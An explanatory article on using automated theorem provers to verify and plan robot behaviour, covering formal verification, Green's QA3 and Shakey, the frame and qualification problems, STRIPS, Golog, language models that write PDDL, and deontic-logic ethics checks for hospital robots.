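# Automated theorem provers and robot behaviour: what a fully correct and fully general solution would require

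## What would it mean to prove that a robot behaves correctly?

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a statement from given assumptions. Mathematicians run provers on conjectures, and chip makers run them on the arithmetic circuits of processors. Since 1969 a smaller group of researchers has tried to connect them to robots. Some want a robot to move only when a prover has proved that the move serves its goal or breaks no rule. Proof appeals to them because it covers every case its assumptions allow, which no number of trial runs can do. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (quoted in Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*).

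*QANAD* (2024) presents a method for analysing robot missions such as carrying medicine around a hospital. In its example, an urgent request requires medicine to reach Room D within 10 minutes with a probability of 99.9%. Past deliveries indicated that one robot could not achieve that probability by either of the two available routes, so the plan sends two robots with the same medicine, one along each route.

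To prove that the robots will meet the request, somebody has to write down, in a formal language that a program can process, what counts as a delivery and what the lifts, doors and people in the corridors may do while the robots are making one.

### Axioms and proofs

An axiom is a statement that a proof takes as true without argument. The delivery robot might start from these:

1. If the robot is in the lobby and the lift works, then riding the lift puts the robot on the third floor.
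2. The robot is in the lobby.
3. The lift works.

A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Two rules are enough here. One joins two lines with "and", and the other derives Q from "if P then Q" and P. Two more lines give the theorem that riding the lift puts the robot on the third floor. The proof is correct even if the lift broke down an hour ago, because no step involves checking the lift.

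Logicians call a prover sound if it approves only statements that must be true whenever all the axioms are. A sound prover will therefore approve sending the robot up in a broken lift, because the third axiom is wrong in that case. A prover is complete if it finds a proof of every statement that follows from the axioms, however long that takes. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that rejects every statement is sound and one that approves every statement is complete.

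A class of questions is decidable if one procedure always stops with the correct yes or no for every question in the class. Decidability requires more than a sound and complete prover. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", has sound and complete provers, but their search may never end when a statement does not follow from the axioms. Someone watching the prover run therefore cannot tell whether it will eventually find a proof.

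Statements in less expressive languages are easier to decide. Propositional logic, which treats a statement such as "door 3 is open" as a single unit, is decidable, although the known procedures can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that statements about whole numbers with addition, but without multiplication, are also decidable. How useful such languages are for a robot depends on what its designers want to ask, and some questions about programs cannot be answered by any procedure.

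### Provers, assistants, checkers and model checkers

A prover has to find a proof, while a proof checker only tests whether each step of a finished proof follows the rules, which is always decidable. The core of a checker can be under a thousand lines of code, but a prover needs elaborate methods to guide its search.

With a proof assistant, a person supplies the main steps, the software fills in routine ones, and a built-in checker tests the result. The presentation *Lean*, about the proof assistant of that name, gives an example of how strict this is. The mathematician Terence Tao could not get Lean's arithmetic routine to prove a step in one of his own papers. He had n > 2, but the step needed 0 < n − 3, which is false when n = 3. Tao added a footnote to the published paper.

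A model checker takes a model of the system, usually a finite set of states and the possible transitions between them, and tests whether a property holds throughout. Suppose the delivery robot's model has 200 positions, 10 battery levels, a drawer that is open or shut, and 12 doors that are each open or shut. That makes 200 × 10 × 2 × 2¹², or about 16 million combinations, and every further door doubles the number. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, regards it as one of the two obvious drawbacks of model checking, along with the labour of writing the model. Theorem proving can handle systems with infinitely many states, but Luckcuck adds that its tools can be harder to learn and its results harder to explain to people without the mathematical background.

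Model checking and theorem proving are both forms of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a written requirement. Robotics researchers mostly use model checking. Of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving, with some papers combining methods. So when a team reports that it has "verified" a robot, it probably means that a program exhaustively searched a model of the robot.

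### If φ, then ψ

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of a verification theorem for an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ (phi), then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ (psi), written φ ⇒ ψ. Whether this implication holds depends on the robot's design, because a different program in the same environment might violate ψ.

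The assumptions φ are short for ordinary software, because its correctness is relative to a fixed and known machine. As Russell and colleagues point out, a robot's designers know its surroundings only in part, so φ must cover far more.

Requirements on behaviour usually concern time, and engineers tend to write them in temporal logic. Its two basic operators are □, "at every moment from now on", and ◇, "at some moment from now on". The instruction to keep patrolling three offices, A, B and C, becomes □◇A ∧ □◇B ∧ □◇C, which means that at every moment the robot still has a visit to each office ahead of it. Tumova's *Formal methods for robot planning* uses this example, with G for □ and F for ◇.

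Engineers do not have to write each formula from scratch. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) catalogues recurring mission requirements with matching formulas. In its hospital scenario, robots fetch towels and other items for the staff, and between errands patrol to keep unauthorised people out of areas such as the radiotherapy rooms. A tool generated the formulas automatically from the mission requirements, but people still had to decide what the mission was.

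For the delivery robot, some candidates for ψ and the parts of φ behind them might look like this:

| Requirement ψ | In symbols | What φ has to include |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters the radiotherapy rooms | □ ¬in_radiotherapy | The map is right, and so is the robot's estimate of its position |
| Every request ends in a delivery | □(request ⇒ ◇delivered) | The lift always comes in the end, and nobody blocks the corridor for ever |
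| A delivery follows each request within 10 minutes, with probability at least 0.999 | □(request ⇒ P≥0.999(◇≤10 min delivered)) | Figures for how often lifts, doors and robots cause delays |
| The robot is at rest whenever it touches a person | □(contact ⇒ speed = 0) | Limits on how people move, what the sensor misses and how well the brakes work |

The contact requirement is simple enough to prove by hand. Suppose the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, it begins to brake 0.2 seconds after its sensor detects a person, it slows by 1 metre per second every second, and it then stays still until the person has gone. At that speed it needs 1.2 seconds to stop, and in that time it covers 0.2 + 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.7 metres. A person walking straight at it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the same time, so the gap between them shrinks by 2.5 metres. If the sensor detects everybody at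 a distance of 3 metres, the robot stops with half a metre to spare, and ψ holds.

Here φ includes the assumptions that nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second and that nobody steps out of a doorway less than 3 metres ahead. A porter running at 3 metres per second violates the first assumption and covers 3.6 metres before the robot stops. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't guarantee the porter's safety because it applies only to corridors in which φ holds.

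In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) built a theorem of this kind by machine for a simulated rescue robot that searches a nine-square grid for a buried person. They first used a model checker to check the robot's program against every possible pattern of "human seen" and "no human seen" inputs. This established a fact about the program alone: if it never registers a human, it eventually registers a visit to every square.

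The team then added three assumptions about the world: the program registers a human exactly when the robot and the human share a square, it registers a position exactly when the robot is there, and the human never changes squares. These imply that the robot eventually finds the human, and an automatic logic tool proved this for the nine squares. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the human could keep moving into squares that the robot has already left.

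Dennis and colleagues think the most crucial thing to verify is the robot's decision-making. They say engineers should replace the global requirement □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, with □B¬bad, that the robot never believes that something bad happens. A "belief" here is an entry in the program's memory. A proof about beliefs needs hardly any φ, but it guarantees only the robot's decisions and not their effects, as the team acknowledges. That may suit an inspector who wants to know whether the robot decides as a trained porter would, given the same information. It is less useful to a patient in the corridor, because "behaves correctly" in the ordinary sense includes what happens to the patient, and proving that requires φ.

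φ can list assumptions about the hospital without describing all of it. In *RoboWorld*, Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues call modelling a robot's environment "very challenging, if not impossible", but they hold that engineers can still capture assumptions about it, and they offer a restricted form of English for doing so. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposes that designers look for the weakest assumptions that still guarantee the requirement, since a weaker φ holds in more places. But designers may have to accept a stronger φ, because people need to understand the assumptions and a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the world still fits the verified model, has to be able to test them efficiently.

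### Where the prover does its work

Engineers can run a prover on the robot's program at design time, before the robot enters a ward, so the search can run for weeks. Webster, Dixon and colleagues examined the high-level planner of Care-O-bot, a robotic home assistant, at this stage, using a model of the robot and its environment. Luckcuck describes a similar check on a pilotless aircraft, in which researchers verified that the decision-making program follows the rules of the air for human pilots.

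A prover can also run on board the robot to find plans. The robot's software passes it a goal, such as "the medicine is in Room D", and axioms about what each action does, and the prover searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The proof that the goal is reachable then contains the plan. Related methods, called formal synthesis, derive a controller from a description of the task. Luckcuck notes that some of these methods could run while the robot is working, and that two of the systems he cites plan only a short distance ahead to limit state-space explosion.

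The remaining use is to approve actions one at a time. Another component, possibly a learned one, proposes a command, and a gatekeeper lets it reach the motors only if it comes with a valid proof or passes a verified test. The gatekeeper's prover may run on the robot or on a hospital server that handles requests from a whole fleet. Luckcuck recommends a similar component, called a governor, for machine learning. The architecture has to let the governor stop a wrong output before it spreads to the rest of the system.

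If the search for a proof fails at design time, the engineers rewrite the program or strengthen φ and try again. If it fails in a robot that plans by proof, the robot has no plan. If it fails at the gatekeeper, the motors receive no command, so the designers need a fallback, such as braking to a halt, that they have already proved acceptable.

### What "fully correct and fully general" asks for

The theorems above all concern one robot with one kind of task in one kind of place. A fully correct robot would never do anything that people would call wrong, even in cases that its φ and ψ did not cover. A fully general method would guarantee this for any robot, task and place, including a hospital wing that opens years after the robot leaves the factory. Achieving both means meeting five demands.

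1. The specification is right. Every behaviour that satisfies ψ has to be one that people actually want. If ψ counts the medicine as delivered once the drawer opens in Room D, it makes no difference to ψ which patient takes it. Russell and colleagues file this under validity ("Did I build the right system?"), as opposed to verification ("Did I build the system right?").

2. The world model is true. Whatever φ assumes about people, lifts, floors and doors has to hold whenever the robot acts, in places that its designers never saw as well as in those they did.

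3. The prover can answer every question that the robot's work raises. For each plan or action that comes up, it has to produce either a proof that ψ will hold or a definite no.

4. The answer comes before the deadline. In the braking example, each extra second of proof search before the robot brakes adds 2.5 metres to the distance at which the sensor has to detect an approaching person.

5. The hardware and software do what the proof assumes. This covers the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the proof to mean anything: the proof checker, for instance, but also the compiler, the processor and the sensors. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion to the article by Russell and colleagues, calls for a general theory to link a system's functional specification to physical states of affairs.

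## Can a robot find its plans by proving theorems?

In the late 1960s the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had a robot named Shakey, a wheeled cart with a television camera, a range-finder and bumpers. It had no arm, so it could move boxes only by pushing them. SRI also had an automated theorem prover, QA3, and Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, explained how the prover could plan for the robot. The user asks QA3 to prove that some state of the world satisfies the goal. If the proof is constructive, meaning that it produces an example of what it proves to exist, the example contains the plan.

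### Reading a plan off a proof

In Green's first example a box is at point b, and the robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. A state, s, is a snapshot of the world, and At(box, b, s₁) means that the box is at b in state s₁. An action is a function that turns one state into another, so push(b, c, s) is the state that results from pushing the box from b to c in state s. There are three axioms:

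- A1. At(box, b, s₁)
- A2. For every s, if At(box, b, s), then At(box, c, push(b, c, s))
- A3. For every s, if At(box, c, s), then At(box, d, push(c, d, s))

The question for the prover is whether there is an s such that At(box, d, s).

QA3 proves a theorem by resolution, which means assuming the theorem is false and deriving a contradiction. It first rewrites every statement as a clause, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or" (∨). For example, "if P then Q" becomes "not P, or Q". When one clause contains P and another contains not-P (¬P), resolution cancels the pair and joins what remains into a new clause. To make two clauses match, QA3 may replace a variable such as s with a longer expression.

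Green added a label that records the replacements made to s. The label plays no part in the logic, but by the end of the proof it holds the plan.

| Line | Clause | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬At(box, d, s) | The question, negated | s |
| 2 | ¬At(box, c, s) ∨ At(box, d, push(c, d, s)) | A3 | |
| 3 | ¬At(box, c, s) | Lines 1 and 2 | push(c, d, s) |
| 4 | ¬At(box, b, s) ∨ At(box, c, push(b, c, s)) | A2 | |
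| 5 | ¬At(box, b, s) | Lines 3 and 4 | push(c, d, push(b, c, s)) |
| 6 | At(box, b, s₁) | A1 | |
| 7 | Contradiction | Lines 5 and 6 | push(c, d, push(b, c, s₁)) |

The robot reads the last label from the inside out: starting in s₁, push the box from b to c, then from c to d. The search ran backwards from the goal, but Green had proved in earlier work that the extracted answer is correct whatever order the prover works in.

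A proof that the goal is reachable does not always give the robot a plan it can follow. Green describes a machine at position a whose first action, i, takes it to either b or c, and nobody knows in advance which. Action j reaches the goal from b, and action k reaches it from c. QA3 can prove that the goal is reachable, but its answer is "i then j, or i then k", and the machine cannot tell from this which action to take after i. Green added axioms for a position test and for "if … then … else", and made the prover reject clauses with two conflicting answers. QA3 can then return a plan to do i, check the position, and do j if the machine is at b or k otherwise.

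### The frame problem

The three axioms describe only what a push changes. If there is also a chair at e, QA3 can't deduce from them where the chair is after the first push, because no axiom rules out that the chair moved. If the goal involves the chair, QA3 will find no plan until somebody adds an axiom that pushing the box leaves the chair where it is. This is called a frame axiom, and the frame problem is the difficulty of writing and using all the frame axioms that a robot needs.

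With m kinds of action and n properties that can change, there are m × n pairs to consider. If a room has 20 kinds of action and 50 properties, and each action changes three properties, the designers need 60 axioms for what changes and 940 for what stays the same. Variables help a little, since Green's frame axiom for pushing covers every object except the pushed one. But if the designers add a 21st kind of action, they still have to consider all 50 properties again.

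Green also pointed out that his frame axiom is not always true. A box pushed by the robot may hit another box and move it.

One could instead write down only what each action changes and let a program assume that the rest stays the same. Raphael (1970), in *Research and Applications*, gives a case where the simplest version of this idea fails. Box B2 stands on box B1, which is at position B, and the robot's database also contains the previously derived fact that B2 is at B. When the robot pushes B1 to C, B2 moves with it, but the program updates only B1's position, so the database still has B2 at B.

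Frame axioms also lengthen proofs. If a ten-step plan depends on the chair still being at e, the prover needs ten extra deductions to carry that fact from the first state to the last. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, lists this as one of two major disadvantages of Green's approach, because the system has to re-establish every unchanged property after each action, including the irrelevant ones. The other is that the system's efficiency depends heavily on how people word the axioms, so the most natural wording may be useless in practice.

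Green's experience supports that complaint. Several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, and many of their versions led to no solution. With a better set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc puzzle easily, keeping only 25 of the 98 clauses it generated. So whoever chose the axioms had done part of the work of finding the plan.

### From QA3 to STRIPS

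By November 1970 SRI had decided to replace QA3 as the robot's planner. Raphael calls the old approach mathematically elegant but "extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations", and he attributes this mainly to the frame problem. He adds that QA3 did not separate planning a course of action from carrying it out.

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson designed the replacement, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), and Raphael included their note on it in his report. STRIPS has a set of facts for each state it considers, and it describes each action by a precondition and two lists. For "push object u from x to y" these are:

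- Precondition: u is at x, and so is the robot.
- Delete list: u is at x; the robot is at x.
- Add list: u is at y; the robot is at y.

Facts that the delete list does not affect stay as they were, so the designers need no frame axioms.

In STRIPS, the prover became a subroutine that tests whether a precondition or the goal follows from the facts in one state. If the prover finds no proof within a set amount of effort, STRIPS uses the unfinished proof to identify the missing facts, then searches for an action whose add list supplies them.

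In Fikes and Nilsson's example, the robot is at a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. STRIPS works out that pushing C would help and that the robot must go to c first, but it leaves the destination of the push open. The robot then has to be at b to push B, so STRIPS fills in b as the destination. The finished plan is to go from a to c, push C to b, and push B from b to k.

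This plan saves the robot a trip, but it requires pushing C to where B already is. The model has an axiom that one object cannot be in two places, but none that two objects cannot be in the same place. The plan may well work if b is a corner of a large room, but if b is a spot on the floor, C will run into B.

STRIPS gave up having a single proof from the initial state to the goal. A proof checker could test the whole of a QA3 plan, but in STRIPS ordinary program code edits the facts between one state and the next. Fikes and Nilsson say they took this step "out of the formal deductive system entirely". Users therefore have to trust the code, the two lists, and the treatment of derived facts such as B2's position. STRIPS records which basic facts each derived fact depends on, and checks that they still hold before using the derived fact.

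The loss was probably smaller than it sounds. Both systems assume that a push moves only the object being pushed, which is false when boxes collide. In QA3 this assumption is at least an axiom that anybody can read and dispute, whereas in STRIPS it is a convention built into the program. According to Levesque and Lakemeyer's *Cognitive Robotics* (2007), the logical basis of STRIPS can also be reconstructed, so its plans can still have a proof behind them.

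### The situation calculus and Golog

Green's states and action functions belong to a formalism called the situation calculus. The computer scientist Ray Reiter later reduced the number of axioms while keeping the same logic. He wrote one axiom for each property that can change, covering all actions at once. Under the axiom for the box's location, the box is at x after an action if and only if the action pushed it to x, or it was already at x and the action did not push it elsewhere. The room with 50 properties then needs 50 such axioms instead of 1,000.

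The "only if" assumes that the axiom mentions everything that can move the box. If visitors sometimes kick it aside, the designers have to include kicking as an action outside the robot's control.

Reiter's axioms also give a mechanical way to test a plan, which he called regression. To find out whether the box will be at d after both pushes, the program works backwards. The box must be at c before the second push, so it must be at b before the first. The program can check this against the initial state alone, without reasoning about change. Levesque and Lakemeyer see a drawback for a long-lived robot, which would have to work back through millions of past actions to answer a question about the present. The robot can update its database after each action instead, but for some sets of axioms no first-order description of the updated state exists.

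Testing a plan is much easier than finding one. Levesque and Lakemeyer think nobody would consider planning a practical way to generate the millions of actions that a long-lived robot might need. Their preferred alternative is Golog, a programming language in which the programmer writes part of the plan and leaves gaps for a reasoner to fill. A Golog program for the delivery robot might be:

1. Go to the pharmacy and pick up the medicine.
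2. Choose any actions until the robot is on the third floor.
3. Go to Room D and check that the medicine is there.

Only the second line requires a search. A program with no gaps needs almost no reasoning, while one that consists only of "choose any actions until the goal is true" leaves the full planning problem to be solved. Between these extremes, the programmer can give as much guidance as the task needs. Levesque and Lakemeyer mention an automated banking agent with a 40-page Golog program, which they say would have been infeasible as a planning problem. Among physical robots that use these or related ideas, a museum tour guide impressed them most.

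A robot that starts moving before it has finished planning can use what it senses along the way, but it can't take back an action that turns out to be a mistake. Golog's successors have a search operator that the programmer can apply to a stretch of the program, so that the robot takes a step only after establishing that it can complete the rest of that stretch. Applying the operator to the whole program makes dead ends less likely but delays the first move, so the programmer has to decide how much of the program the robot should search before acting.

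### Clearing a block

All the plans so far have a fixed number of steps. Suppose instead that a robot has to clear a block with an unknown number of blocks stacked on it. The plan has to contain a loop or refer to itself. For example, if something is on the block, the robot first clears that thing using the same plan and then moves it to the table.

Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger studied this problem in *How To Clear A Block*. They used a version of the situation calculus in which plans are objects that a prover can reason about, and built the frame axioms into the resolution rule. Even so, they found that the simplest planning problems, such as this one, require inductive proofs with "challenging generalizations".

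The trouble arises in the inductive proof, which assumes that the plan works for shorter towers and shows that it then works for taller ones. If block y stands on block x, the plan can clear y by assumption, and it remains to show that moving y to the table clears x. But the assumption guarantees only that y ends up clear, and the robot may have put another block on x in the meantime. The proof works if one proves something stronger from the start, for example that the plan clears a block and moves only the blocks above it. A person may think of this stronger theorem quickly, but a prover has to find it without being given it.

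A child can clear a block, and so can a short program that a person writes, but it is hard for a prover to discover such a program together with a proof that it works for every tower. The prover's difficulty therefore has little to do with how hard the task is for a robot arm.

### The qualification problem

The qualification problem concerns what must be true for an action to succeed, whereas the frame problem concerns what the action leaves unchanged. The delivery robot in the previous section had the axiom that if it is in the lobby and the lift works, riding the lift puts it on the third floor. But a working lift may be too full for the robot to enter. A fire alarm may send the lift back to the ground floor, or somebody may have wedged a bed in the doors upstairs. The designers can add a condition for each of these, but there will always be others they haven't included.

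Adding conditions makes planning harder, because the robot has to prove each one before it can use the axiom. It has no sensor on the third floor, so it cannot prove that the doors there are free. The prover therefore never finds a plan when the list of conditions is long, although shortening the list makes the axiom false on some days.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed circumscription as a way round this. Roughly, the program assumes that the only obstacles are those its facts imply. If its facts don't imply that the door is wedged, it concludes that the door is free. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1996) describes such conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. McCarthy says that a program might act on its plan at once, or first look for further facts that would require changing it.

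This is reasonable in everyday practice, but it isn't sound, because even if every stated fact is true, the plan can still fail because of something nobody stated.

Many practical planners use a similar shortcut, the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the database as false. For example, if the database doesn't record a person in a corridor, the planner treats the corridor as empty. Levesque and Lakemeyer call this a very strong assumption for a robot because, together with the assumptions that usually accompany it, it amounts to complete knowledge of the initial state.

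### What "provably correct" meant for Shakey

In his 1969 paper, Green makes a much stronger claim about correctness for programs than for robots. He also used QA3 to write small computer programs, such as one that puts a pair of numbers in order, and he says that programs written by this method have no errors. About the robot, he says that descriptions of the real world, "axiomatic or otherwise", are at best approximations. The method of proof is the same in both cases. The axioms about numbers and lists can hardly be false, because they define what the program works on, but the axioms about pushing describe a floor at SRI and can be false of it.

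The predicted results of Shakey's actions were often slightly wrong. Shakey had no grip on a box, so the box could slip. The floor was uneven, nobody knew how the weight was distributed inside the objects, and during a push the robot could sense only whether its bumper was still touching the box. Green therefore wanted the robot to push, back up, look, compare the box's position with the predicted one, and plan again from the box's actual position. The proof was still useful because it included what should be true after each step, which the robot could check with its sensors to within some tolerance.

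Green went further and argued that feedback lets designers choose simpler and less accurate axioms, which can shorten proofs. This is good engineering, but the robot's success then depends on whether repeated pushing and looking eventually brings the box close enough to its target, rather than on the proof. Green's only comment on this is "Hopefully, the process converges."

Replanning also works only for mistakes that the robot can undo. If a box ends up half a metre off course, the robot can push it again. But if the delivery robot knocks a patient over because its axioms left out a doorway, making a new plan afterwards doesn't help much.

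A "provably correct plan" was thus a case of φ ⇒ ψ, with the axioms as φ and the goal as ψ. Green's method ruled out mistakes in reasoning, such as trying to push a box before going to it, but he expected problems with the axioms.

### Planners and language models

Levesque (2019), in *Programming Cognitive Robots*, still teaches students to build robots that decide what to do from explicitly represented knowledge. He contrasts this approach with training robots on massive amounts of data, which he calls the current fashion in much of AI. That fashion has since grown stronger, and in 2025 and 2026 many of the most prominent robotics projects train large neural networks to turn camera images and a typed or spoken instruction into movements without using axioms.

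Logical planning is now used mostly in the upper layer of a robot's software, which plans in large steps such as "fetch the medicine" while other programs control the wheels and arms. Many planners at this level take problems written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which describes actions by their preconditions and effects, much as STRIPS did. These planners usually search with specialised algorithms rather than a general theorem prover.

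The main change since about 2023 is that language models can write the PDDL. A nurse types a request, the model translates it into objects, initial facts and a goal, and a conventional planner searches for the plan. In some systems the model also writes the preconditions and effects of the actions. A sound planner excludes steps whose preconditions are false, which a language model might include if it wrote the plan directly. A separate program can also replay the finished plan and check that every precondition holds.

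None of these checks tests whether the model translated the request correctly. Suppose the nurse types "Take the insulin to Room D and don't leave it unattended", and the model writes only the goal that the insulin is in Room D. The PDDL is valid, the planner finds a plan, and every precondition holds. The robot then leaves the insulin on a table in an empty room. A planner can detect a goal that no sequence of actions reaches, but it has no access to the sentence the nurse typed. She could spot the missing condition if the system showed her the goal in ordinary words before the robot set off.

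## Can a robot prove that an action is permitted before it acts?

A planner such as STRIPS accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the shortest route to Room D leads through the radiotherapy rooms, the planner will use it unless somebody has written a condition that rules it out. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed the opposite default, in which a robot performs an action only if a prover has shown that it is permissible. The proof starts from a code of ethics that people have chosen and written in a deontic logic, which has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.

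A robot that never moved would obey this rule, so Bringsjord and colleagues also want the robot to perform every relevant obligatory action, except where the available actions tie or conflict.

### From a code of ethics to a proof

In outline, the method works like this:

1. Human overseers choose a code of ethics. They may mix ethical theories, for example by using utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and strict duties for mercy killing. The code also needs specific rules that classify medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.
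2. Logicians translate the code into formulas.
3. They add facts that have nothing to do with ethics, such as general truths about the order of events in time and the floor plan of the hospital.
4. For each meaningful action, a prover searches for a proof from all these formulas that the action is at least permissible.
5. If the automatic methods reach no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour while human overseers settle the matter. They use software that lets them put questions to provers and build the answers into their own reasoning.

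In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) justifies the last step by saying that "machines are such dim reasoners".

The overseers must also be able to read the proofs. Green's QA3 used resolution, and Bringsjord and colleagues consider resolution proofs impenetrable to almost everybody. They prefer natural deduction, in which the reasoner makes an assumption, derives something from it and then discharges the assumption, much as mathematicians argue on paper.

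### When the code is silent

Standard deontic logic, the simplest version, adds one operator to propositional logic. Ob(P) means that P ought to be the case, and P is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, or ¬Ob(¬P). Two of its axioms matter here:

- If Ob(P → Q) and Ob(P), then Ob(Q).
- If Ob(P), then ¬Ob(¬P), so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Suppose the hospital's code never mentions windows, and a patient asks the delivery robot to open one. The prover cannot prove that opening the window is forbidden. It also cannot prove that opening the window is permitted, because nothing in the code implies ¬Ob(¬open). Under the 2006 rule, the robot leaves the window shut and calls an overseer.

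A laxer rule would let the robot do anything that it cannot prove to be forbidden. The robot would then open the window, but it would also be allowed to do any harmful thing that the code's writers forgot to forbid. The strict rule is safer for a machine in a hospital, but it requires a much longer code. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this and say that a real code would classify every basic action that the hospital's robots can perform.

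### Two robots in intensive care

The worked example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, then 14 years away. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should recover. Robot R2 looks after patient H2, who is in severe pain and needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end H1's life support without authorisation so that five people on waiting lists get her organs (the action *term*). R2 could delay H2's drug to save the hospital money (the action *delay*).

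Standard deontic logic does not represent agents. It can express that pain relief ought to be provided, but not which robot ought to provide it. The paper therefore uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which Yuko Murakami had axiomatized and shown to be decidable. This logic adds two operators, Ought(R1, P), which means that R1 ought to see to it that P, and Does(R1, P), which means that R1 sees to it that P.

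The outcomes depend on what both robots do. The authors grade them with plus and minus signs, and exclamation marks make a grade stronger:

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 keeps life support on** | +!! | − |
| **R1 ends life support** | −! | −!! |

The four candidate codes are J, a harsh utilitarian code; O, which is closer to common sense; and J\* and O\*, which extend J and O to the second robot. The overseers use the prover to check whether the best outcome, +!!, follows from each code.

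| Code | What it requires | Does +!! follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | Ought(R1, term) | No |
| O | Ought(R2, ¬delay) | No |
| J\* | Everything in J, and Ought(R2, delay) | No |
| O\* | Everything in O, and Ought(R1, ¬term) | Yes |

O\* gives Ought(R1, ¬term), and because it includes O, it also gives Ought(R2, ¬delay). If both robots do what they ought to do, then Does(R1, ¬term) and Does(R2, ¬delay) hold, and the outcome is +!! (the top left cell of the first table), so the query about O\* succeeds. The query about O fails because O has no rule for R1, so H1 may or may not survive.

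The step from "ought" to "does" relies on an assumption that the paper calls natural and key, that the robots meet all their stringent obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P. In symbols, the assumption is Ought(R, Ought(R, P)) → Does(R, P). The codes contain only a single "ought", so someone must also establish that their obligations are stringent. The paper leaves this to the human overseers and their software.

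This assumption covers most of what a hospital would want to know about the robots. The proof doesn't refer to R1's program, camera or arm, so the theorem would still be true if R1 pulled out the wrong plug while tidying up and H1 died. The prover tested the code of ethics by working out what would happen if two perfectly obedient robots followed it. This is useful because O looks harmless and a committee could easily overlook a missing rule among several thousand. But the four queries help people choose a code before the robots start work, and don't show a robot proving that its next action is permissible, which is what the method is meant to achieve.

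### Jones and the surgery

The 2006 paper ends with three problems for its own approach. One is that people working with the robots will sometimes fail to do what they ought to do. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic handles such failures badly. In the paper's version of his example, a surgeon, Jones, ought to perform a life-saving operation. Here s means that he performs it, and t means that he tells the patient he will.

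1. Ob(s). Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. Ob(s → t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → Ob(¬t). If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. He doesn't perform it.

All four can be true together, and the authors would bet that this has happened in some hospital. But a prover can continue:

5. Ob(s) → Ob(t), from line 2 and the first axiom.
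6. Ob(t), from lines 1 and 5.
7. Ob(¬t), from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬Ob(¬t), from line 6 and the second axiom.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so once Jones has skipped the operation, the prover can prove that any action is permissible, including ending H1's life support. Requiring the robot to prove that an action is permissible before it acts would then no longer restrict what it does.

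Logicians have repaired this in several ways. One is to give the obligation operator a second argument for the circumstances, so that Ob(t | s) means that t is obligatory given s. The duty to tell the patient given surgery then need not conflict with the duty to keep quiet given no surgery, provided that the logic limits when a conditional duty becomes an unconditional one. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues were still trying to mechanise logics that can handle such duties.

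### Four million formulas

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Formalising it requires generalising over robots, humans and states of affairs: for every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p would injure y, then x ought to see to it that p does not come about. Horty's logic as used in the hospital example isn't expressive enough for that. The authors expect to need richer logics, which they would translate into first-order logic so that fast existing provers can handle them. First-order logic isn't decidable, so the robot would lose the guarantee of an answer.

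Bringsjord and colleagues estimate that the code, the background truths and the facts about the hospital would total at most four million formulas. They say that provers could already reason over sets of that size fast enough when people know the domain in advance.

The figure offers limited reassurance, because the number of formulas is a poor measure of how hard a proof is to find. QA3 had trouble even with the few axioms of the Tower of Hanoi. A query that chains together twenty rules about who is responsible for whom may take longer than one that looks up a single rule among four million. Designers also have to decide what a robot should do when the search runs out of time, and the rule that it consults a human doesn't help much if the patient has stopped breathing.

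### "Any robots in any environment?"

The remaining problem is generality. The paper says its approach cannot work for every robot in every environment, but also says it is unfair to expect this, since one can regulate only behaviour that is open to ethical analysis. If people cannot formulate a code for a robot, the method cannot be used. The paper strongly recommends against deploying robots in life-or-death situations where the relevant experts can't express the governing principles in clear English.

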